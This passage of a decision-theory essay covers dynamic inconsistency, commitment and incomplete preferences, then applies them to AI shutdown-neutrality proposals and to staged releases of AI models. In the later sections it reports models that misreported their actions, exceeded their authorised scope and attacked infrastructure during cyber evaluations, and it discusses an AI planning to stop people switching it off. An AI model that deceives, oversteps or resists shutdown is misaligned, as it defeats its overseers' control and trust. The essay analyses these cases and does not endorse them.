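Frieda would have to give up her attitudes to risk only if both demands held, and neither view supports both. If both sets of preferences count, she has to compromise between them, but she doesn't have to change them.

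Thoma takes another argument more seriously. Suppose that before the draw Frieda can pay a small fee to bind herself to gamble. She knows she would otherwise take the million, so she pays. Her strategy is dominated, because another available strategy, gambling without paying, would have left her with more money whatever happened in the lottery. R. A. Briggs made this argument in 2015 in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*. Frieda's attitudes violate the sure-thing principle, which requires that if you prefer one option whether or not some event occurs, you also prefer it before you know.

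Frieda pays to avoid inconsistency, and the complaint is that paying leaves her with something she would have rejected from the full menu. She can't be faulted for inconsistency at the second stage, because she keeps to her plan once she has paid.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replies that gambling without the fee was never available to Frieda, because she would not have gone through with it. Thoma finds this unconvincing, since the option was unavailable only because Frieda insists on following whatever preference she has on arrival, and that policy needs a defence.

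Thoma thinks the dominance objection to Frieda's strategy succeeds only if her ends concern outcomes alone. If her feelings about prospects counted as ends too, even a dominated strategy could be rational. Suppose you toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets some sweets, and you could add a few more for free if the friend on your left wins. You might refuse because you want their chances to be equally good. Your choice is then dominated, because it leads to the same outcome if the friend on your right wins and a worse one if the friend on your left wins.

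But if only outcomes count, rationality leaves people some freedom about risk. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and can swap 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Neither choice is clearly a better way to get cookies, so both seem rational. By the same reasoning, Frieda may rationally gamble on arrival even though she would prefer the certain million. She can then skip the fee without changing her attitudes to risk. She was wrong to pay, but the argument doesn't show that her attitudes were irrational.

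The diner can't use this escape, because she knows exactly what fish and steak are like, and at the table she prefers the steak itself, not just a prospect of it. If she orders fish, she acts against her preference among outcomes, which Thoma thinks is irrational in its own right.

Thoma's argument requires that we can judge a whole course of action by where it leads. If only separate choices can be rational or irrational, the dominated strategy is unfortunate but needn't involve a mistake. The argument doesn't require Frieda to care, on arrival, about a risk she has already survived.

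### Can you pump yourself without a mistake?

Yan's *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* defends a view of this kind for people who can't rank their options. Suppose someone can't rank coffee against tea, even if one is slightly better than usual. One day she can have either a superior tea or an ordinary coffee. Whichever she takes, she may then swap it for a slightly worse version of the drink she passed up. She takes the coffee. If she swaps it for ordinary tea, she will end up with a worse tea than she could have had, so it seems she should keep the coffee.

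The next day the coffee is the superior drink. She takes the ordinary tea and may swap it for ordinary coffee. By the same reasoning, it seems she should keep the tea.

Yan shows that these verdicts conflict with two other plausible principles. The first is that one series of choices can be more rational than another only if the choices within it are more rational. So keeping the coffee must be the more rational choice on the first day, and keeping the tea on the second. The second principle is that, where only the value of the options matters, one choice can be more rational than another only if the available options differ in a way that favours it. But she is choosing between the same ordinary coffee and tea on both days, so each would have to be favoured over the other.

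Yan keeps these two principles and gives up the claim that it is less rational to make a series of choices one knows will turn out worse than another. Both swaps involve only fallacious inconsistency, so if Yan is right, fallacious inconsistency need not be irrational even when the chooser foresees it.

Yan thinks it doesn't help to judge the series separately from the choices in it. When the agent is holding the coffee, either drink is fine on its own, but swapping would complete a bad series. If nothing settles the conflict between these verdicts, she has no overall rational guidance. If the verdict on the single choice always takes priority, the verdict on the series never affects what she should do. If the verdict on the series takes priority, what she should do depends on something other than the available options.

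Yan argues that letting past options count would be the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of letting costs that one can't recover influence a decision. If Hillary has half built a canal, the money she has spent is no reason to finish it. Similarly, the superior tea is gone whatever she does next, although she lost an opportunity rather than money.

The comparison is inexact because honouring past spending can make Hillary finish a canal that isn't worth finishing, whereas the drinker who keeps the coffee doesn't give up a better drink. Yan accepts that the drinker may use the past to decide between options she can't rank, much as she might toss a coin, but denies that she must. This answers the objection only if we already agree that avoiding a worse final outcome can't give her a reason at the second step, which is the point in dispute.

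Yan's other argument compares the agent with two parents who have the same preferences and are choosing a drink for their child. One parent picks coffee or tea, and the other decides whether to keep it or swap it. Neither can improve the result by changing only their own choice. They may end up with a worse drink than they could have got, but neither has made a mistake. Yan sees no relevant difference between this case and one person choosing at two times.

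But parents who could talk beforehand could easily remedy this by agreeing to keep whatever the first one picked. If they didn't bother, we might fairly blame them for failing to plan, even if neither made a bad choice. Yan excludes the corresponding remedy for a single person by assuming that she can't make resolute choices. The conclusion therefore applies to someone whose plans don't influence her later choices.

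Ahmed's test gives a different result for the same drinker. On each day her first choice has the structure of the tree with A+, A, B+ and B, so whichever branch she takes, she might finish with a drink she would reject from the full list. The test doesn't depend on her caring about the superior tea after it has gone, because she can apply it before her first choice, when every drink is still available. Even if Yan is right that swapping is no mistake when she does it, she has a reason before she starts to change how she is disposed to choose. She could, for example, make a habit of keeping whatever she picks first. Her choice would then depend on its history as well as on the menu, which goes beyond the choice functions that Ahmed tests, but Yan allows this and the drinker would lose nothing by it.

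## How do commitments change later choices, and can they prevent inconsistency?

A commitment removes options from the later menu. The diner could phone the Harbour and ask the kitchen not to serve her steak, which would reduce N from {fish, steak} to {fish}. Some commitments, such as a deposit or a long-term contract for computing power, only make an option more expensive. We can treat these as replacing the option with a worse version.

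The phone call works because the diner's tastes at the table differ from her tastes on the pavement. A naive diner wouldn't make the call, since she expects to order fish anyway, and a resolute diner doesn't need it. Without the call, a sophisticated diner would settle for chicken at the Corner, so its value to her is the difference between fish and chicken.

### When a commitment changes nothing

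Suppose a chooser acts alone, and her choice function stays the same and satisfies both alpha and beta-plus. If she removes an option r that isn't in C(M), every first-stage optimum is still on the menu. By alpha they are all still acceptable, and by beta-plus nothing else becomes acceptable, so she accepts exactly what she accepted before. If she paid to remove r, she wasted the money. She may even regret removing r, because if every optimum later becomes unavailable, r might have been the best option left.

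A chooser who violates beta-plus can gain from such a removal. The job-seeker would accept A+ or B but not A, so ruling out A doesn't change what she would accept today. If A+ then expires, only B is left, so she can't end up in A, the lower-paid job. But if she instead turned down A+ to commit herself to B, A would become acceptable, which would cause the fallacious inconsistency.

The result also assumes that nobody else responds to the commitment. Suppose the firm that threatened a price war signs contracts that oblige it to cut prices if a rival enters. The contracts remove the option "share", which the firm would have chosen after entry. A rival that knows about the contracts and would lose money in a price war stays out. The firm then earns 10 instead of 4, so the contracts are worth up to 6 to it. If the firm kept them secret, the rival might enter anyway, and the firm would have to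 fight.

Similarly, a law requiring zero inflation would reduce the government's cost from 39 to 30, provided people believed the law would hold.

### One glass and no more

A commitment also helps the drinker who wants one glass of wine but takes two once she has accepted the first. In *Rational choice*, the host offers before the party to hold her to one glass. She then chooses between none and one, and takes one. She could have stopped at one without the limit, since nobody was going to force a second glass on her, but her own choices would have led her to no wine or two glasses.

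A promise to drink at least one glass would have the opposite effect. It would remove only the option of no wine, which she would never have chosen from the full menu, but she would then take two glasses rather than one.

Ahmed also proves a more general result. If someone fails his test of the whole pattern of choices but foresees her own choices, there is some tree in which she would strictly prefer being bound to an acceptable outcome over choosing for herself. Ahmed informally describes this as a willingness to pay, but his proof covers only free commitments. If the host charged a dollar for the limit, "one glass, minus a dollar" would join the list of outcomes, and she would presumably reject it because the list also includes one glass at no charge. As with Frieda's fee, neither buying the limit nor going without it would then lead to an outcome she accepts from the full list, and Ahmed's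 definition of foresight doesn't settle which she should do.

### What lost flexibility costs

Commitments also prevent people from responding to news. Suppose a project cannot be undone once it has started. Starting now will yield 10 in good conditions and −8 in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. The expected value is 1, which is better than never starting. But by next year the conditions will be known, and starting then would yield 9 if they are good and −9 if they are bad. Someone who waits will start only in good conditions, so she will get either 9 or 0, an average of 4.5.

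Waiting leaves her 1 worse off in the good case and 8 better off in the bad one, so on average it is better than starting now by 3.5. She gives up that 3.5 if she commits herself to starting now, and the full 4.5 if she commits herself never to start.

All of the 4.5 comes from what she learns. If she waited and learned nothing, starting late would be worth 0 on average, the same as not starting. Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment quasi-option value. The OECD traces the idea to Henry (1974) and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Developing a wild area is a typical case, because the developer can't restore it if people later value it highly. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how this relates to later work by Dixit and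 Pindyck on business investment, where a firm can also gain by waiting to learn more about its returns.

The argument for waiting depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would come with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If people could find out only by starting the project, waiting would teach them nothing. In the example, the best choice would then be to start now, for an expected payoff of 1.

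Someone who keeps her options open may also misuse them. Suppose she plans to start only if the news is good but, after bad news, starts anyway with probability q because she has grown attached to the project. Waiting is then worth 4.5 × (1 − q). This is better than starting now if q is below 7/9, or about 78%, so even an unreliable planner may do better by staying flexible. A commitment that barred her from starting only after bad news would restore the full 4.5, but she would have to specify in advance what counts as bad news, and someone would have to enforce the commitment.

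### Foresight without commitment

Often no suitable commitment is available. A sophisticated chooser then works backwards from her last choices, rules out every plan she knows she wouldn't carry out, and chooses the best remaining plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) shows that this can lead her to a dominated plan, meaning that another plan would have turned out better whatever happened.

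The example, with numbers I have added, uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chooser dislikes unknown odds, so she treats a bet on black alone, or on yellow alone, as having a 20% chance of winning. Someone will toss a coin and then draw a ball. The chooser can take a bet before the toss or choose one after it.

| Plan | What it pays | Value before the toss |
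|---|---|---|
| Bet now | $1, plus $100 for heads and black or for tails and yellow | 34.3 |
| Wait, then bet on red | $100 for red | 33.3 |
| Wait, then bet on black after heads or on yellow after tails | $2, plus $100 for heads and black or for tails and yellow | 35.3 |

Before the toss, the third plan gives her a known one-third chance of the $100, because the coin is equally likely to pick either of two colours that together make up two-thirds of the balls. But once the coin has landed heads, she faces a bet on black, which is worth only 22 to her, while a bet on red is worth 33.3. She would bet on red instead, and she would do the same after tails.

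Because she foresees this, she considers the third plan out of reach and bets now. She keeps to the plan she made, so she isn't inconsistent, but avoiding inconsistency costs her a dollar compared with the third plan, whichever way the coin lands and whichever ball comes out.

### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

A resolute chooser would follow the third plan and bet on black after heads, even though by then she would prefer to bet on red. Jaffray treats the person at each node as a separate self. If the selves don't cooperate, the result is sophisticated choice. McClennen described resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". In the simplest arrangement, the first self gives orders and the others obey.

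Comparing every plan at the start can take too much computation, even in decision trees of moderate size. It also isn't obvious why a later self should follow the chosen plan. Jaffray replies that the selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier. Jaffray then looks for arrangements that demand less than full obedience.

Jaffray calls the least demanding commitment "justifiable choice". Each self makes only moves that belong to at least one undominated plan, but chooses freely among them. This is enough to prevent money pumps. Paying to return to an earlier position is never part of an undominated plan, because someone who refuses has the same opportunities and keeps the fee.

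Avoiding dominated plans doesn't always give the first self more of what she wants. In the urn example, justifiable choice rules out betting now, so the chooser waits and then bets on red. Her plan isn't dominated, because it pays $100 if the ball is red, while the third plan pays only $2 in that case. But before the toss, her plan was worth 33.3 to her, less than the 34.3 that betting now was worth.

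Justifiable choice does not always avoid dominated plans either. In another of Jaffray's examples, two undominated plans start with the same move, and the later selves follow one plan or the other depending on what happens next. Each of their moves belongs to an undominated plan, but together the moves make up a dominated one.

To prevent this, Jaffray's stronger procedure starts from a list of plans, each of which gives the highest expected gain under some assignment of probabilities. None of these plans can be dominated. The procedure then works backwards through the tree, and each self picks the continuation she likes best among those that still fit a plan on the list. It always ends with an undominated plan, but it may require large sacrifices from some selves.

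Jaffray therefore also considers selves who will give up no more than a fixed amount relative to the best they could otherwise secure. After heads, the chooser values betting on black 11.3 less than betting on red, so she will carry out the third plan only if her limit is at least 11.3. If the limit is too low, there may be no undominated plan that all the selves accept.

### Counting foregone options

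Someone may also keep to her plan because the options she has given up still affect how she judges those that remain. Machina suggested something similar for risks that are already over. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) examines this effect of forgone options for people who minimise regret.

They describe a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam may be hard or easy. The following payoffs satisfy their conditions.

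| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Worst regret today | Worst regret tomorrow, if she ignores foregone options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 | not available |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Today she plans to play and then study. Tomorrow she can no longer study on both days. If she ignores that option, playing again has the lower worst regret, so she puts off studying once more. Like the farmer, she has learned nothing new, and her case is both fallible and fallacious. If she still measures regret against all three plans, her worst regrets remain 6 and 8, so she studies.

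A sophisticated student who ignores foregone options would know today that she won't study tomorrow. She would have to choose between studying on both days and playing on both, each with a worst regret of 8, and would give up the plan with a regret of 6. If she counted the foregone option, she could keep that plan.

Halpern and Leung's method uses two menus: the plans a chooser can still carry out, and the plans against which she measures regret. She picks the available plan with the least regret. If the second menu never changes and she learns nothing new, each plan's regret stays the same, so removing plans from the first menu can't change the order of the rest. Halpern and Leung prove that she then has no preference reversals, meaning that a plan she once judged best remains among the best as long as it is available. The absence of reversals in this sense rules out only fallible inconsistency,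 but the fixed order also rules out the fallacious kind.

They also show that someone who minimises regret can't be sure of avoiding reversals unless she counts the options she has given up. Imagine a second student with the same payoffs, except that studying on both days would earn her nothing even if the exam is hard. Her best plan is to play on both days. Tomorrow the two students will have the same options, payoffs and beliefs. If they ignore what they have given up, they must make the same choice, so at least one will abandon her plan.

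### When news arrives

Counting forgone options is no longer enough once the chooser learns something. In Halpern and Leung's example, the exam can be short or long as well as hard or easy. The student has already played today, and studying on both days is so unattractive that it never affects the comparison. This is how much she would regret each choice for tomorrow.

| Choice for tomorrow | Hard and short | Hard and long | Easy and short | Easy and long |
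|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Play | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

She has two theories about the exam. Under one, the exam will certainly be hard and short, and under the other, the remaining three cases are equally likely. She trusts the second theory less, so she multiplies any regret it predicts by 0.6. She judges each choice by the theory that makes it look worse.

Studying has an expected regret of 1 under the first theory and 5/3 under the second, which the weight reduces to 1. Playing has an expected regret of 0 under the first theory and 2 under the second, which the weight reduces to 1.2. So she plans to study.

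Before she has to choose, she learns whether the exam is hard or easy.

- If it is hard, the first theory gains credit, since it was certain of this while the second gave it only a one-in-three chance. The weight on the second theory therefore drops to 0.2. Studying now has a worst regret of 1 and playing only 0.6, so she plays.
- If it is easy, only the second theory survives, and the exam is equally likely to be short or long. Studying has an expected regret of 2.5 and playing 1.5, so she plays.

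She abandons her plan whichever piece of news she gets, because of how she combines her theories. Before the news, she judges playing by a single theory across all four cases, but afterwards what she has heard determines which theory matters and how much weight it gets. Her reason can't be that she learned the exam was hard, since she would have done the same on learning that it was easy. The options she gave up aren't the cause either, because she has counted them all.

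Halpern and Leung give a further condition on beliefs that prevents such reversals. Roughly, one must be able to work out a plan's overall regret from its regrets after each piece of news. Someone with a single probability distribution meets the condition. For people with several theories, it resembles the condition under which Sarin and Wakker found the worst-case rule to be consistent. Halpern and Leung say that people's beliefs often don't satisfy such conditions in practice.

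### A rule that remembers better plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, proposes a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent uses foregone options only to break ties between plans it would otherwise accept, whereas the student needs them to calculate every regret.

The rule builds on one that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents with incomplete preferences. Under Bradley's rule, the agent discards every option that is worse than another, then every option it considers as good as a discarded one. The second step makes a difference only if the agent's preferences aren't transitive. Petersen also requires that no earlier plan was strictly better, which keeps Kay from taking A after she has passed up A+.

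Unlike a resolute chooser, an agent following this rule never acts against its current preferences, since it picks only from plans it now finds acceptable. For the same reason, the rule doesn't help someone whose tastes change; it is for agents whose preferences are stable but incomplete. At the table, steak is the only dish the diner finds acceptable, but the diner used to strictly prefer fish, so no dish satisfies both of the rule's conditions.

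The article proves that the rule also keeps naive choosers of this kind consistent under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. Sophisticated choosers don't need that restriction, but they do need the added condition, because working backwards with Bradley's rule alone can lead them to a dominated plan. Resolute choosers avoid such plans in any case.

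### Does the rule fill in the gaps?

Petersen's interest in incomplete preferences comes from a problem in AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing AI systems that have no preference between being switched off sooner or later, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Some critics argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would come to act as if its preferences were complete in order to avoid bad trades. This is known as trammelling.

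*Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences would have reason to make commitments that fill them in. In one example, a person prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. In a simple version of the argument, she is equally likely to receive a mushroom pizza that she can swap for anchovy or an anchovy pizza that she can swap for pepperoni. She has no preference for making either swap on its own. But refusing both gives her an even chance of mushroom or anchovy, while accepting both gives her an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. Accepting both is clearly better, so she has a reason to commit to doing so in advance. She then behaves like someone who ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

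Petersen's rule forbids her only from refusing both swaps. She may accept both, accept only the first and be sure of anchovy, or accept only the second and have an even chance of mushroom or pepperoni. In response to the trammelling worry, Petersen replies that we shouldn't confuse what an agent happens to choose with what it has to choose. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't rank hay against water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But it could just as well have gone to the water, so it hasn't acquired a preference for hay.

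A commenter on the article objected that this distinction doesn't matter for Thornley's purpose. The commenter argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had a complete ranking, so all the trammelling happens at the first moment. An AI system might pick a plan that involves keeping people from switching it off, and then carry it out. Thornley's proposal includes further requirements meant to exclude such plans.

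The pizza example gives both sides some support. Petersen is right that the rule allows three plans and doesn't favour any. But each plan is also the best one under some complete ranking. For example, someone who ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom would accept only the first swap, and someone who ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy would accept only the second.

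The critic's case gets stronger as plans cover more choices. If the same pair of possible swaps will come up again tomorrow, and the person cares equally about both days, she can't plan to accept only the first swap today and only the second tomorrow. On average, that would give her one anchovy pizza, half a mushroom pizza and half a pepperoni pizza over the two days, whereas accepting every swap would give her one anchovy pizza and one pepperoni pizza. By looking ahead, she therefore rules out a combination of two plans that were each acceptable for a single day, and no single ranking would have recommended that combination.

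Petersen accepts that if a useful agent lets people switch it off, its preferences must be incomplete. So the two sides agree that the gaps in its preferences must remain. They disagree about whether it is enough for several plans to be acceptable at the start, or whether the gaps must also show in what the agent does afterwards. The second requirement seems closer to what matters for Thornley's purpose, because people who want to switch a system off have to deal with the plan it is carrying out, not the ones it might have picked.

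The article's formal results concern offers the agent didn't foresee. If these only give it new ways to reach outcomes it already knew about, it remains as free as before to choose among the acceptable ones. If they bring new outcomes, it may lose some of that freedom, because a newly discovered option can show that an earlier one was worse than something it could have had. But Petersen proves that this loss is limited, given certain assumptions about which options the agent can compare. When outcomes are sorted into classes so that the agent can rank everything within a class and nothing across classes, it always remains free to choose between the best outcomes from different classes. Pepperoni and mushroom form one class and anchovy another, so the choice between pepperoni and anchovy stays open. These results don't cover chance events. For offers the agent does foresee, Petersen relies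 mainly on the distinction between what it may choose and what it must choose.

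## Does the staged release of AI models show either kind of inconsistency?

In a staged release, an AI developer gives a new model to a small group, such as outside testers or a few selected companies, before giving it to more people. The developer watches how the model behaves and how people use it, then decides whether to widen access, leave access as it is or withdraw the model.

Whether a staged release is dynamically inconsistent depends on what the company had planned and what it learned between decisions. Outsiders may see broken plans when a company calls a model too risky to publish and then publishes it nine months later, or plans a launch for October and cancels it in September.

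### Reversible and irreversible steps

The way a developer provides access to a model determines what the developer can do later. If the model runs on computers the developer controls and customers send it requests, the developer can later narrow access or cut it off. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download copies that the developer can't recall. While access is limited, the developer can still choose withdrawal, limited access, wide access or publication, but after publication the other three options are gone. Leaving publication until last therefore preserves the option value of waiting for more information.

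Once a developer has published a model's weights, only one outcome is left, and the developer has to accept it. Publishing can be a mistake, but the developer can't afterwards be inconsistent about whether to publish. If the remaining outcome was optimal at the start, the choice is consistent. Otherwise, no outcome that was optimal at the start is still available, and the remaining one is second best. Any inconsistency must therefore lie in the choices that lead up to publication.

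### Four questions about a change of course

When a developer departs from what people expected, four questions help to classify the change.

- Was the plan stated beforehand? We need evidence of what the developer found acceptable at the start.
- Did information arrive? If the developer would have planned the later choice had it known the new facts, it is no more inconsistent than the diner who heard that the fish was frozen.
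- Did the aims change? A developer that has learned nothing new may still come to give revenue or safety more weight. If it then drops a plan it could have carried out, the case is fallible, and usually fallacious too.
- Which options had gone? If the developer accepts something it had rejected, the answer tells us whether the choice is second best or fallacious.

The answers can overlap. A rival's launch provides new information and also removes the option of being first to market. An organisation's aims may change because different people are in charge, and then it is doubtful whether we should treat it as a single chooser.

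### Plans that outsiders can't see

The plan is often the hardest thing to establish. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) that a plan someone abandons never shows up in what she does. Economists therefore look for what O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) called "smoking guns", such as someone giving something up to restrict her own later choices.

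Repeated choices can rule out naivety. Suppose two restaurants normally serve the same dishes, including steak. One evening only the first has run out of steak, and a diner goes there. Another evening only the second has run out, and she goes there instead. If she has stable tastes and a single best plan each evening, she can't be naive. The dish she planned to order on each evening was also available at the same restaurant on the other evening, so if she were naive, each plan would have to be better than the other, which is impossible. A sophisticated diner could make these choices to avoid being tempted by steak.

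This method needs at least two comparable choices, and a developer releases each model only once, in conditions that don't recur. A single sequence of choices shows much less. Blow, Browning and Crawford devised a test of whether one consumer's spending over time fits a model of present bias. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this test is too permissive, because for some combinations of prices a consumer passes it whatever amounts she buys.

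Their own method also assumes that people can rank all their options and have one best choice at each stage. Under that assumption, fallible and fallacious inconsistency always occur together, so we couldn't use the method to tell which of the two a developer had shown, even with a long record of choices.

A published release plan makes up for some of this. It resembles an experiment in which participants write down what they intend to do and come back later to choose. Echenique and Tserenjigmid say that such experiments are notoriously difficult to run and that it isn't clear exactly what one can infer from them.

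Company announcements are even harder to interpret, because companies know that regulators, customers and rivals will read them. In a release plan, a company also tends to name only the course it intends to take, not every course it would accept. We can still identify a fallible case from such a plan if the company later refuses to take that course although it still could. To recognise a fallacious case, we also need to know which courses the company had rejected.

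Safety frameworks are more useful for that. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the April 2025 version calls for a halt to further development when a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore ruled out continuing development without such safeguards more than a year before it designated any model as Critical. If it later continued without them, having learned nothing new and while it could still halt, it would be accepting an option it had rejected.

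### A missed test

The following example is an illustration and doesn't report any developer's reasoning.

A developer that has finished training a model can release it after outside testing (T), release it without such testing (R) or hold it back (H). Testers would find flaws that the developer could then repair, so T is better than R. But the developer can't rank H against either, because a release would bring revenue and help users, while holding back would avoid risks that even a tested model carries, and it has no settled way of weighing these. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and given all three options it would accept T or H but not R.

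The testers are free only in June, and the developer doesn't have to decide about the release until September. In June it is leaning towards holding the model back, so it lets the testing slot go. By September the choice is between R and H. Nothing on the menu is better than R any more, so R has become acceptable, while H is as acceptable as before:

C(M) = {T, H}, N = {R, H}, C(N) = {R, H}.

The inconsistency is purely fallacious. If the developer now releases the model, the public gets an untested version when it could have had a tested one. The developer has learned nothing and its aims are the same. The only change is that T is no longer available.

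As with Kay's holiday, this depends on the gap in the ranking. A developer that ranked T first, R second and H last would also release the model untested, but as a second-best choice.

If testing is free, the developer could have avoided the problem by booking the testers in June, which would have kept both T and H open. But if testing costs money, the developer might pay for the tests and then hold the model back anyway. That is worse than holding it back without paying, so the developer would have rejected it from the full menu too. Each branch could then end in an option the developer would have rejected at the start, as with the two jobs that each came in a better-paid and a worse-paid version.

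In this example, tests lead only to repairs, but real test results usually also help a developer decide whether to release the model at all. That information may make testing worthwhile even if the developer then doesn't release the model.

### GPT-2

OpenAI used staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model. In February it published a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), for fear that people would use it to generate misleading or abusive text. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

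OpenAI's decisions in February and November concerned different options. In February it decided against publishing the full model immediately, and in November it published the model after watching what people did with the smaller ones. It had said in February that it would discuss its approach again in six months, and in May it described a plan to publish larger versions over time.

OpenAI had also gained information, and said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Outside researchers had published their own replica of the full model in August, so OpenAI had also lost the option of keeping such a model out of circulation by withholding its own. If that was the option it had most wanted, publication was its second best.

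The November release isn't either kind of inconsistency, though none of this shows that OpenAI judged the risks correctly. Each step was irreversible because OpenAI published the weights every time, but by releasing the smaller models first, it could have stopped at any point before the most capable version.

### GPT-6 Astra

Seven years later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI published a plan two days before it began to carry it out. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had designated as Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to make the model available soon but to limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, then expand access through Daybreak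 Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model would reach all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". According to OpenAI's page for business customers, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was available by the following week in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and through the API, which developers use to build it into their own software.

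OpenAI announced the limited start and the wider access together, and then widened access. Its choice about general use of the model matched its plan. An observer who saw only the first day's restrictions might have thought that OpenAI had rejected wide access and then changed its mind.

The weeks before the launch are a harder case. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It was unwilling to release the model in August but willing to in September.

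Both the information and the options had changed by then. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Another set of tests followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

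OpenAI also released the model with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, so this was a different option from the one it turned down in August. The company had given the missing safeguards as its reason for waiting, so we aren't inventing this difference afterwards to make its choices look consistent.

These were the company's own tests, and later evidence was less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. That is a reason to question the decision to release GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't make the decision inconsistent, because a developer can follow its plan faithfully based on incomplete evidence.

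### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI intended to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. In some tests the model misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

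OpenAI planned an October release, then rejected that plan and did something else, although it could still have carried the plan out. This is not an inconsistency, because new test results explain the change. If OpenAI had known in advance how the model would behave, it would presumably not have made the plan. Without the test results, the change would look both fallible and fallacious.

One could object that this defence is too easy, because a company chooses which tests to run and how bad a result must be before it cancels a launch, so it can present a change of aims as a response to evidence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short, and that Jain said it was hard to combine this persistence with staying inside set limits. A company that had come to care more about limits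 and less about persistence might have cancelled the release over results it would once have accepted.

OpenAI's earlier statements count against that reading. On 1 September, almost four weeks before the cancellation, OpenAI said that it had paid particular attention to whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope, and that developing such models requires a willingness to slow down when protections are insufficient. These statements amount to a rough plan to release a model if it behaves well enough and to wait if it doesn't. OpenAI followed the first part of that plan with GPT-6 Astra and the second with GPT-6.1 Astra.

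The statement is less precise than a real plan because it doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its scope before OpenAI holds it back. It makes a sudden change of aims less likely but can't rule out a gradual one.

### Whether the bar moved

Two more models that OpenAI released that autumn invite the same suspicion. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. Releasing Terra while holding back GPT-6.1 Astra need not be inconsistent, because they are separate models with separate test results. Help Net Security reports that Terra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations and the obstacles it had met. Astra had got worse in those respects.

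OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both arrived in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API at the same time, without a limited initial release like the one in September. OpenAI had announced that step for GPT-6 Astra, not as a rule for every later model, so skipping it didn't break any stated plan.

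Its cyber restrictions, however, became stricter. In September, OpenAI had expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new models had tighter default limits, which made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

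Again, test results explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In early tests, the new models were also worse at resisting attempts to get round their rules. A company that intends to relax the safeguards on one model hasn't committed to relaxing them on a more dangerous one.

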